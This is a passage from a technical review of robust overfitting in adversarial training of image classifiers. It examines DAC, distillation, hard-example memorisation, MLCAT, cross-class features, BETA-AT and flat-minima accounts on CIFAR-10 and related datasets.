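Their second measure does use the network's scores. For a network with logits $z(x)$ and an attack that turns each image $x$ in a set $S$ into $x'$, the adversarial certainty is

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{Var}\big(z(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (z_k - \bar z)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar z$ is the mean logit. The variance runs over the classes for one image, and the average runs over the images. (The first version of the paper took the square root as well, so its values are on a different scale.) On training adversaries, the last checkpoint had a higher adversarial certainty than the best one. This is direct evidence that the logits spread out as robust test accuracy fell.

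The scale of the logits strongly affects adversarial certainty but has no effect on robust accuracy. For example, with four classes and logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the variance is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. Halving the logits cuts the variance to 0.75 and the confidence to 0.71 but doesn't change the predicted class.

The measure can also be high when confidence is low. Logits of 4, 4, 0 and 0 have a variance of 4, which is higher than in the first example, but the network gives two classes equal probability and its confidence is only 0.49. And because the formula for adversarial certainty doesn't use the label, it can't show whether confidence exceeds accuracy. High confidence may be justified if the network classifies nearly all its training adversaries correctly.

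### The two-step update

The training method, DAC (short for "decrease adversarial certainty"), adds a step to each update of ordinary adversarial training:

$$\theta_{t+0.5} = \theta_t - \lambda\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{AC}(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_{t+0.5} - \gamma\, \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t+0.5})$$

The method first attacks the training images using the current weights $\theta_t$, measures the adversarial certainty, and moves the weights a distance set by $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers it. It then attacks the images again using the new weights and takes a normal step, of size $\gamma$, to reduce the robust loss $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ on the new adversaries. With this extra work, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 143 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for a variant with only one step.

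Shrinking the logits is one easy way to lower the confidence in the first step. It doesn't change any predicted class, but it does change the update that follows. Suppose a two-class problem has two training adversaries, an easy one with a margin of 4 and a misclassified one with a margin of −1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is about 41 times larger for the misclassified one. Halving both margins reduces that ratio to about five, so the next update gives relatively less weight to the misclassified example. This is one way confidence could affect robustness through training, though the experiments with DAC did not isolate it.

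### Results with DAC

Zhang, Backes and Zhang trained most of their networks for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 as Rice and colleagues did. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. "Fall" is the difference between the best and last checkpoints.

| Network and base method | Best without DAC (%) | Last without DAC (%) | Fall (points) | Best with DAC (%) | Last with DAC (%) | Fall (points) |
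|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 45.71 | 39.66 | 6.05 | 48.20 | 42.78 | 5.42 |
| PreActResNet-18, TRADES | 48.06 | 44.99 | 3.07 | 48.96 | 46.40 | 2.56 |
| PreActResNet-18, MART | 46.01 | 44.68 | 1.33 | 47.69 | 47.24 | 0.45 |
| WideResNet-34, standard | 51.94 | 45.84 | 6.10 | 53.33 | 49.75 | 3.58 |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 52.63 | 47.74 | 4.89 | 53.99 | 51.80 | 2.19 |
| WideResNet-34, MART | 50.31 | 44.89 | 5.42 | 51.48 | 47.65 | 3.83 |

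DAC improved robust accuracy at both the best and last checkpoints in every row. But for standard adversarial training on the smaller network, it raised the best checkpoint by 2.49 points and the last by 3.12, so about nine tenths of the drop from best to last remained. DAC reduced the drop more on WideResNet-34, removing about two fifths of it under standard training.

The remaining fall is a problem for the claim that confidence drives robust overfitting. The researchers also found that adversarial certainty differed much less between the best and last checkpoints with DAC than without it. If rising certainty were the main cause of the fall, a much smaller rise should have led to a much smaller fall on both networks.

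On other datasets, DAC sometimes widened the fall from best to last AutoAttack accuracy. With standard adversarial training on SVHN, it raised the PreActResNet-18's best accuracy from 46.02% to 48.23% but its last accuracy only from 39.52% to 40.68%, so the fall grew from 6.50 to 7.55 points. For WideResNet-34, the fall grew from 7.79 to 8.09 points on SVHN and from 2.70 to 3.42 points on CIFAR-100. Across the six combinations of dataset and network with standard adversarial training, DAC reduced the fall in AutoAttack accuracy in only three, although the paper describes it as consistently reducing robust overfitting.

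The measured benefit of DAC for WideResNet-34 on SVHN depends heavily on the attack. DAC raised the best accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 53.43% to 67.95%, a gain of 14.52 points, but under AutoAttack it rose by less than one point, from 49.50% to 50.42%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from attacks that PGD failed to find. Croce and Hein had traced such failures to very confident networks, so a failure after training that deliberately lowered confidence is surprising.

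### How much certainty to remove

To test whether less certainty always means more robustness, Zhang, Backes and Zhang took the last checkpoint from standard adversarial training and trained it for one more epoch with DAC. They repeated this with certainty steps $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2.0. Larger steps lowered the network's certainty on its training adversaries. Robust test accuracy rose with the step size up to about 1.3, then fell.

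When they started from the best checkpoint instead, the gains were smaller and robust accuracy had not begun to fall at a step of 2.0. They explain both results by a "feasible region" around the current weights, within which lower certainty helps. Outside it, adversaries made with the new weights are less useful because those weights are too far from the old ones. But nothing marks the edge of this region except the point where robust accuracy starts to fall, so the explanation fits any outcome of the experiment.

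A better-controlled comparison used checkpoints taken every 20 epochs. From each checkpoint, the researchers trained one network for one more epoch with DAC and another for one more epoch without it. The networks trained with DAC had lower adversarial certainty and higher robust accuracy. Since each pair started from the same weights, the certainty step must have produced the improvement. But that step changes the weights in many ways besides shrinking the logits, and the comparison can't show which of those changes helped.

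The choice of measure also affected the result. Instead of targeting the variance of the logits, one can lower the network's confidence or raise its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities. The figures below are for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD.

| Measure of certainty | Best (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 49.23 | 41.51 |
| Confidence | 51.14 | 44.40 |
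| Entropy | 51.00 | 44.27 |
| Variance of logits | 52.20 | 45.55 |

Reducing confidence directly gave about two thirds of the benefit of reducing logit variance. Variance may have done better because its gradient stays large when the network's confidence is very high. For logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the derivative with respect to the largest logit is 1.5 for variance but only 0.05 for confidence. As that logit grows, the derivative of variance keeps rising while that of confidence approaches zero. If this explains the advantage, variance did better because it acts more strongly on the weights, and the result is little evidence that variance is closer to the true cause.

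DAC_Reg, the variant that needs less computation, adds adversarial certainty to the loss as a penalty and takes a single step. It worked nearly as well on PreActResNet-18, reaching 47.02% at the best checkpoint and 42.41% at the last under AutoAttack. On WideResNet-34, however, it lowered accuracy from 51.94% to 44.99% at the best checkpoint and from 45.84% to 44.24% at the last. The gap between the two checkpoints shrank from 6.10 points to 0.75, but only because the network never became as robust.

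The timing of DAC mattered mainly for the best checkpoint. Starting it at epoch 101 or 151 gave last-checkpoint accuracies of 45.84% and 45.68% under twenty-step PGD, about the same as the 45.55% from using it throughout. Best-checkpoint accuracy was 52.20% with DAC throughout, but 50.49% and 49.85% with the later starts. The benefit at the end of training thus seems to come from the late epochs, when robust overfitting happens, while the higher peak depends on lower certainty earlier in training.

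### What the theorem proves

The final version of the paper adds a theorem about a much simpler problem. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d + 1$ features. One feature is robust: it equals $y$ with probability $p$, which is above one half, and the attacker can't alter it. The other $d$ features are only weakly informative, with a mean of $\eta y$ and random noise, and the attacker can shift each of their means by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong label. The classifier is linear:

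$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w}\right)$$

A larger $w$ makes the classifier rely more on the robust feature. The theorem concerns a single gradient update of $w$ on adversarial examples with a shift of $\varepsilon$. Within a certain range, a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the classifier's adversarial certainty on those examples and makes the updated classifier more robust to a strong attack at test time.

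In the proof, though, adversarial certainty is no longer the variance of logits. It becomes a function of $R$, the classifier's robust accuracy on the training attack:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{8}\left(2R^2 - 2R + 1\right)$$

A stronger attack lowers $R$, which automatically lowers "certainty" when $R$ is above one half. Separately, it makes the weak features less useful, so the update moves $w$ further towards the robust feature.

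For example, let $d = 100$, $\eta = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$ and $w = 5$. Increasing the training shift from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts $R$ from 0.81 to 0.65 and certainty from 0.086 to 0.068. It also makes the update to $w$ about 1.6 times larger. The change in $\varepsilon$ produces both effects, and the update doesn't depend on certainty. DAC instead keeps the perturbation limit fixed and changes the weights to lower certainty. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and a second theorem, for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, has the same structure.

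Wei and colleagues found that robust overfitting is more severe at larger perturbation limits. If larger perturbations protected a network by making it less certain, one would expect the reverse. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a single update rather than hundreds of epochs, but it does mean that the theorem can't explain why robustness falls late in training.

### Other methods that lower certainty

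Zhang, Backes and Zhang found that two methods with other aims also lower adversarial certainty. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. Consistency regularisation penalises a network for giving different outputs when the attack starts from differently augmented copies of the same image. Adding either one to standard adversarial training lowered certainty at both the best and last checkpoints.

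They take this as support for the importance of certainty, but the size of the improvements suggests otherwise. On PreActResNet-18, AWP reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.75% at the last checkpoint and consistency regularisation reached 48.08%, compared with 42.78% for DAC. With both methods, accuracy fell by less than 0.6 points from the best checkpoint to the last. Neither method targets certainty, yet both prevented the decline far better than DAC, which does. Lower certainty could simply be a by-product of fitting the training adversaries less closely.

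Adding DAC to AWP or to consistency regularisation still raised AutoAttack accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 1.1 points on average. The comparisons covered the best and last checkpoints for each method on top of standard training, TRADES and MART. Reducing certainty therefore has some benefit beyond what these methods already provide, though it is modest in most cases.

### Confident teachers and softer labels

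Later work varied confidence in the training targets instead of penalising it in the network's outputs. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, studied knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with four robust teachers from RobustBench. Teacher and student accuracies are measured under AutoAttack, and the fall in student accuracy is measured between the best and last checkpoints under twenty-step PGD.

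| Teacher's RobustBench entry | Teacher's outputs | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Student's fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2021LTD | Less confident | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 |
| Rebuffi2021Fixing | Less confident | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 |
| Gowal2021Improving | Very confident | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 |
| Bartoldson2024Adversarial | Very confident | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 |

The most robust teacher produced one of the least robust students. The two pairs of teachers differed in their predictions on images that the attack had altered to fool the student. The last two teachers gave nearly all the probability to one class, usually the correct one, so their students learned from nearly one-hot labels.

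The four teachers differ in many ways, so Lee and Chung also varied the confidence of a single one, the Rebuffi teacher, by mixing the true label into its outputs. As they mixed in more of the true label, the student's robust overfitting grew worse and its "adversarial variance" rose. Adversarial variance measures how much predictions on attacked images change when the student is trained on a different sample of data. (It is unrelated to the variance of logits in adversarial certainty.) The experiment gives stronger evidence that confidence plays a causal role than anything in the DAC experiments, because the teacher, the student and the images stayed the same. The mixed targets were also more accurate by the dataset's labels, so the teacher's errors can't explain the result.

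Even here, confidence may not be the root cause. A teacher remains confident when the perturbation that fools the student has little effect on the teacher, and Lee and Chung regard this mismatch as the central cause. They counted the images on which the student's attack had about the same effect on the teacher's output as an attack made against the teacher. With the Bartoldson teacher, training on these 4,839 images gave a robust accuracy of 44.00%, slightly more than the 43.05% from training on the other 45,161.

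Weighting each image in proportion to the entropy of the teacher's output reduced the student's fall from 5.44 points to 0.93. This weighting makes confident targets count for less, but it also changes which images the student learns from most, so either effect could explain the improvement.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead attributes robust overfitting to a basic limitation of the min-max objective. Its BETA-AT method avoids this limitation by using a margin-based loss for the attack rather than cross-entropy.

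Experiments with softened labels suggest that it also matters which images a network is confident about. Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then applied label smoothing with a factor of 0.9 to part of the set. This moves a tenth of the label's probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly, so very high confidence no longer minimises the loss. Softening the labels of the hardest images raised robust test accuracy by about as much as removing those images. Softening the labels of the easiest images lowered robust test accuracy, even though networks fit those images most confidently.

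## Which examples, features and losses drive the decline

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that confidence is more harmful on some training images than on others. Several groups have looked for a narrower cause of robust overfitting. Some attribute it to particular training images or to the features a network uses to recognise them, and others to the loss that the network minimises or the attack maximises.

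### Fitting random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network has the capacity to memorise adversarial training examples. They assigned each CIFAR-10 training image a random class and trained a Wide ResNet against ten-step PGD with perturbations limited to 8/255. Since nothing in an image predicts its random label, the network can fit these labels only by memorising individual images.

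TRADES fit the training images even when their true labels were replaced. Without augmentation, weight decay or dropout, the network gave the assigned label to 99.55% of the attacked training images, but its robust accuracy on test images was 0.15%. Plain adversarial training did not converge on the replaced labels, although both methods reach almost 100% accuracy on the training set with true labels.

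Dong and colleagues traced plain adversarial training's failure to fit random labels to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights can abruptly change the most damaging perturbation of an image, and the gradient changes with it. TRADES is more stable because its loss on clean images dominates early in training. When the researchers started plain adversarial training on clean images and gradually shifted the emphasis to attacked ones, it also fitted the random labels, so the network had enough capacity. When only some labels were random, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong ones, much as robust accuracy peaks partway through ordinary adversarial training.

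They also used these networks to test whether four complexity measures could explain robust generalisation. Three did not reliably track the gap between robust training and test accuracy. The fourth, the flatness of the robust loss around the weights, tracked it better.

### Hard images and one-hot labels

Dong and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting starts from images that lie close to the border between two classes. A permitted perturbation can carry such an image up to the border or across it, so a sensible prediction for the altered image would be uncertain. The one-hot label still demands full confidence in one class. They argue that the network learns the easy images first and memorises these unsuitable labels later, at the cost of robustness on new images. (Later work has developed the idea that such labels act as label noise.)

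The researchers offered two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit was small, which is when few images can reach a border. Second, the same images were hard for different networks. The researchers ranked the training images by robust loss under two networks and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.85 for two networks of the same design, which means they put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order. It was 0.78 for a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-18.

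Neither result shows that fitting the hard images causes the decline. A small limit makes every part of the task easier, and an image can be consistently hard without contributing to the decline. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average robust loss over a full training run, then trained new ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs, each on a class-balanced subset of 10,000 images. Training on the easiest 10,000 produced no robust overfitting, while training on a random 10,000 did. Training on the hardest 10,000 produced even more severe overfitting, and the networks never became usefully robust.

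The easiest images look much alike, and some of the hardest are ambiguous or mislabeled, so the subsets differ in more than difficulty. When Liu and colleagues started with the easiest training images and gradually added harder ones, the harder images still improved robustness, but only with early stopping.

In a further run on the full training set, they divided the images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average loss on four of them. The loss on the easiest group fell quickly at the start, while the loss on the harder groups fell fastest late in training, just as robust test error rose. Since the loss was falling, the network's confidence in the labels of hard adversarial training examples must have been growing during the decline. This is close to a measurement of what Dong and colleagues' account predicts about confidence.

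### A penalty on sudden confidence

To stop the network from memorising one-hot labels, Dong and colleagues used temporal ensembling, a method from semi-supervised learning. The method keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predicted probabilities for each training image and updates it every epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i)$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, a prediction loses half its weight in about seven epochs. The training loss then penalises any distance between the prediction on the attacked image and this average, rescaled to add up to one as $\hat p_i$:

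$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big\{ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - \hat p_i\big\|_2^2 \Big\}$$

The weight $w$ rises gradually to 30. Suppose there are two classes and the average gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. Raising that probability to 0.9 on the attacked image would cut the cross-entropy by 0.41 but add 5.4 to the penalty. The combined loss is lowest at about 0.61, so confidence can rise only gradually, as the average does. For an image the network fitted early, the average is already close to the one-hot label and the penalty hardly matters, so the method acts mainly on the hard images.

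The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing here applies to every training image. In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each picks low-loss images for the other to train on, so that both avoid images with doubtful labels.

| Method | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.64 | 44.92 | 47.74 | 41.84 |
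| Label smoothing | 53.70 | 48.90 | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| Co-teaching | 51.27 | 50.52 | 49.60 | 48.49 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.79 | 54.83 | 50.59 | 49.62 |

Over three runs, the fall in accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 6.23 points with standard training and 1.01 points with temporal ensembling. Label smoothing removed only about a fifth of the fall, which suggests that lowering confidence on hard images matters more than lowering it everywhere. But temporal ensembling's running average comes from clean images, so its penalty also pulls predictions on attacked images towards predictions on clean ones, as TRADES does. In the same experiments, TRADES alone had a smaller fall than standard training. Dong and colleagues did not separate the two effects, and they reported the networks' accuracy but not their confidence.

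### Removing images by their loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They first trained networks at perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255 and sorted the training adversaries by loss. At small limits, most adversaries had a small loss and robust overfitting did not occur. Robust overfitting did occur at large limits, where many adversaries had small losses and many others had large ones.

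Either small-loss or large-loss adversaries could be responsible for the decline in robust accuracy, so one study removed each group in turn while training a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255. It removed small-loss adversaries from the beginning of training, but large-loss adversaries only from about epoch 100, because removing those earlier could have made training unstable. Robust accuracy still fell substantially without the large-loss adversaries, but it did not fall without the small-loss ones. The results were similar for CIFAR-100, SVHN, a wider network and $\ell_2$ perturbations.

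Yu and colleagues also divided the small-loss adversaries into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards. They found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. They suggest that as a network becomes more robust, some attacks become comparatively weak, and that training on these weak adversaries causes the overfitting.

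Removing images shrinks the training set, so minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) keeps every image and tries to raise the loss only on training adversaries whose loss is below a threshold. One version trains the network with its weights shifted in the direction that most increases the loss on these adversaries. The other multiplies each small loss by the factor that brings it up to the threshold. The results below are for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

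| Method | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling seems to eliminate robust overfitting under PGD, but under AutoAttack the network is far less robust than the standard one. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to a known weakness of loss scaling against attacks that rescale the logits, and say they included the version only to test their explanation. It is a poor test because multiplying a loss by a positive factor doesn't change the direction of its gradient, so the update still pushes the correct class's logit up. With cross-entropy, this push normally shrinks toward zero as confidence approaches 1, but loss scaling prevents that. At a correct-class probability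 of 0.9, for example, the loss is 0.105 and the scaling factor is about 14, which raises the push from 0.1 to 1.4.

The version with weight perturbation is a much more convincing defence, but it builds on AWP, which perturbs the weights using all the training adversaries. With AWP alone, AutoAttack accuracy in the same study fell only from 49.94% to 49.69%, so singling out the small-loss adversaries does not explain why the decline was prevented. It raised the best accuracy by less than a point.

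Yu and colleagues also define "small loss" broadly. Their threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.5, which corresponds to a correct-class probability of 0.22. For CIFAR-100 it was 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.018, compared with 0.01 for guessing evenly among the 100 classes. MLCAT therefore acts on many examples that the network has barely begun to learn, as well as on those it predicts confidently.

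### Whether the two accounts conflict

The loss on a hard image falls during training. It may be large at epoch 90 and small at epoch 150, once the network has memorised the image. Liu and colleagues' loss curves show this fall happening as robust test error rises. Dong and colleagues would call such an image hard, and Yu and colleagues would count it among the examples whose loss became small after epoch 100, the group they found most harmful. The two groups may therefore be describing the same images, although Yu and colleagues present their finding as a disagreement with Dong and colleagues, who in their reading hold large-loss data responsible.

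Removing small-loss adversaries does not distinguish between the accounts either, because both predict that it will prevent the decline. An image drops out of training when its loss falls below the cut-off and returns if the loss rises again, so the network cannot fit any image closely, whether easy or hard.

The only real conflict between the two accounts comes from Yu and colleagues' removal of large-loss adversaries. If memorising hard images causes the decline, removing them at epoch 100 should have prevented much of it, but it didn't. However, the network could still memorise the remaining images of middling difficulty, and the smaller training set would also have made overfitting worse. By contrast, co-teaching, which also leaves out high-loss images, cut the fall in accuracy under PGD from 7.72 points to 0.75, and Lee and colleagues improved robust accuracy by removing the hardest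 images. The two accounts seem to describe the same images at different stages, though nobody has explained why Yu and colleagues' removal failed where the others worked.

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, tracked the share of training adversaries in each range of loss. The share in the most confident range surged as robust overfitting began. Unlike adversarial certainty, which ignores the label, loss depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. Confidence also surged on the clean versions of the training images, which the network had never trained on. When they ranked the clean images and the adversaries separately by loss, about 90% of the most confidently predicted images were the same in both rankings.

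The timing alone doesn't show that the surge causes the decline, because the drop in the learning rate could cause both. Lin and colleagues so also tested removing the high-confidence examples, which reduced robust overfitting. Their most detailed comparison used ordinary training, where the gap between training and test accuracy was 4.84 points. Removing the images that the network had predicted confidently before overfitting began widened the gap to 5.57 points. Removing those it became confident about only later narrowed it to 4.42. These effects are small, but they agree with Yu and colleagues' finding that the harm in adversarial training comes from late confidence rather than early confidence on easy images.

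### Features shared between classes

None of these experiments shows what a network loses when it memorises hard images. Wei and colleagues propose that it loses cross-class features, which help to identify more than one class. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from cats and frogs, but not cars from trucks.

To measure how much a network relies on such features, Wei and colleagues used its last layer, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of features. For an attacked test image $x$ from class $i$, with features $g_1(x), \dots, g_n(x)$ and last-layer weights $W_{ij}$, they recorded how much each feature contributes to the logit of class $i$:

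$$A_i(x) = \big(g_1(x)W_{i1}, \dots, g_n(x)W_{in}\big)$$

They averaged this list over the images in each class and computed the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between the averages for every pair of classes. A similarity near 1 means that two classes draw on the same features in the same proportions, and a similarity of 0 means that they share none. The class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up the positive values:

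$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0)$$

Between the best and last checkpoints of a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the CAS fell from 25.6 to 9.0 and robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of classes, similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.10. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with $\ell_2$ perturbations, and in a vision transformer. For one adversarially perturbed image of a car that only the best checkpoint classified correctly, a map of the influential pixels covered the car and its wheels at that checkpoint, but only the roof at the last.

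The network had a higher CAS at epoch 10 than at the end of training (16.7 against 9.0) but a lower robust accuracy (36.9% against 42.5%), so CAS is not in itself a measure of robustness. The evidence is also mostly correlational, because Wei and colleagues did not restore the lost features while keeping everything else the same.

Their explanation does connect the loss of these features to one-hot labels. Wheels raise the truck logit as well as the car logit, and a one-hot label for a car penalises any probability given to trucks. Early in training, wheels still lower the loss because they separate vehicles from animals. Once the network has learned that distinction, it can lower the loss further only by relying on features unique to cars. A soft label that gives trucks a probability of, say, 0.1 stops penalising the truck logit once the prediction reaches that value. When Wei and colleagues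 trained with soft labels from a teacher network, CAS was similar at the best and last checkpoints.

They support this with a theorem about a three-class linear classifier, where each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares another. Above a certain perturbation limit, minimising the robust loss sets the weight on the shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would increase robust accuracy. Label smoothing raises that limit. But the theorem is about minimising the average loss over the whole distribution of images, so a classifier with unlimited data would drop the shared features too. This doesn't fit well with Wang and colleagues' finding that generating more images removes the decline.

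Wei and colleagues' results at large perturbation limits also bear on the hard-image account. Robust overfitting weakens as the limit rises beyond 8/255. Robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. If larger perturbations simply made one-hot labels less suitable, the fall should have kept growing. Wei and colleagues explain this by saying that networks trained at large limits learn fewer shared features in the first place, so they have fewer to lose. The networks' best CAS was 18.9 at 12/255 and 17.5 at 16/255. A simpler possibility is that training at large limits is so hard that the network memorises less.

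On this account, confidence on adversarial training examples should rise as the network stops assigning probability to related classes. Wei and colleagues did not measure this confidence, and it cannot be inferred from CAS, because doubling every last-layer weight would double the logits and raise confidence but leave every cosine similarity unchanged. The loss of shared features is therefore more than a scaling of the logits, and unlike such scaling, it can change predictions.

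### The clean loss

Adversarial training never shows the network a clean image, but it still lowers the loss on clean images. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, argue that robust overfitting originates in this reduction of the clean loss. They split the robust loss into the clean loss and the increase caused by the attack. In ordinary training, which minimises only the clean loss, this increase also became much larger on test images than on training images as training progressed. Accuracy could not have revealed this gap, because robust accuracy was close to zero throughout.

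To test the idea, they subtracted part of the clean loss during adversarial training with a single-step attack:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, the gap between robust training loss and robust test loss narrowed, but it probably would have done so whatever the cause of robust overfitting. At $\alpha = 1$, only the increase in loss due to the attack remains. A network can bring that to zero by giving every image the same output, which leaves no gap because the network has learned nothing. The gap also depends on the size of the logits, so it can shrink without any improvement in robust accuracy.

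TRADES provides a rough test of whether minimising the clean loss leads to robust overfitting, because it gives that loss less weight relative to the effect of the attack. In Dong and colleagues' three runs with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under PGD fell by 2.77 points with TRADES and 7.71 with standard adversarial training. But TRADES had a much smaller advantage in Rice and colleagues' experiments with wide networks. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they cannot explain why minimising the clean loss should lead to robust overfitting.

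They found that the training attack also contributed by growing less effective. The increase in loss it caused, as a fraction of the increase from fifty-step PGD on the same images, declined throughout training. The loss became more sharply curved as a function of the input, which makes the worst perturbation harder to find in a few steps. Their remedy penalises the largest differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. With ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 48.73% at the best checkpoint and from 40.42% to 45.11% at the last, leaving about three fifths of the fall between the two checkpoints.

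If this account is right, confidence on clean training images should grow along with confidence on adversarial ones. Li and Spratling recorded losses, gradients and curvature but not confidence. Lin and colleagues' measurements fit the prediction, but the 90% overlap they found makes it hard to tell which of the two kinds of confidence matters.

### The attack's loss

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that would fool the network. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, consider this flaw the cause of robust overfitting. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The loss is 2.21, but the prediction is still correct. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The prediction is now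 wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so the attack selects the first perturbation.

Their alternative, the best targeted attack (BETA), maximises a wrong class's logit minus the correct one. It searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the network misclassifies the image. Training still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls this training method BETA-AT. The table compares ten-step versions of PGD training and BETA-AT for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. APGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

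| Test attack | PGD training, best (%) | PGD training, last (%) | BETA-AT, best (%) | BETA-AT, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 46.74 | 39.90 | 45.67 | 45.39 |
| Forty-step PGD | 45.91 | 39.45 | 45.22 | 45.00 |
| Ten-step BETA | 43.64 | 40.21 | 44.54 | 44.36 |
| APGD | 44.36 | 42.62 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

BETA-AT lost at most 0.3 points under any of these attacks. It is less clear how large a decline it prevented, because the loss for PGD training ranged from 6.84 points under ten-step PGD to 1.74 under APGD. The APGD figure is somewhat doubtful, because APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet the last checkpoint had higher accuracy under APGD than under PGD.

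A flawed attack loss can't be the whole cause. Temporal ensembling kept cross-entropy in its attack and still removed most of the decline, and so did co-teaching. The flaw should also matter least when the decline sets in. The cross-entropy loss can be written as

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

When the logits are far apart, the largest term usually dominates the sum, so maximising the loss is nearly the same as maximising BETA's difference. The two attacks differ most when the network is unsure among many classes, as in the example above, but late in training it is confident about most training adversaries. With two classes the objectives are always equivalent, so if this account is right, two-class problems should show no robust overfitting.

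BETA-AT may succeed partly because it searches more thoroughly. On CIFAR-10 it runs nine searches per image where PGD training runs one, and Robey and colleagues did not compare it with PGD restarted nine times. If the stronger search finds adversaries that the network cannot easily fit, confidence on training adversaries should grow more slowly under BETA-AT than under PGD. They reported each method's accuracy but not its confidence, so this prediction is untested.

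## Sharp minima and adversarial weight perturbation

Dong and colleagues found that the flatness of the robust loss around a network's weights tracked robust generalisation better than the other measures they tried. The idea that flat minima generalise better is older than adversarial training. The training loss forms a surface over all possible weight settings, and training ends near a low point, or minimum. The test loss forms a similar surface with its low points in slightly different places. This displacement raises the test loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. Robust overfitting might therefore be a drift from flat minima into sharp ones.

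### Two measures of flatness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, turned this idea into two numbers. Let $L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta)$ be the average robust loss of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\nu$ be a change to those weights. The average-case and worst-case measures are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta+\nu)\big] - L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\nu}\, L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta+\nu) - L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta)$$

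where the change to each layer $l$ must satisfy

$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\, \|\theta^{(l)}\|_2$$

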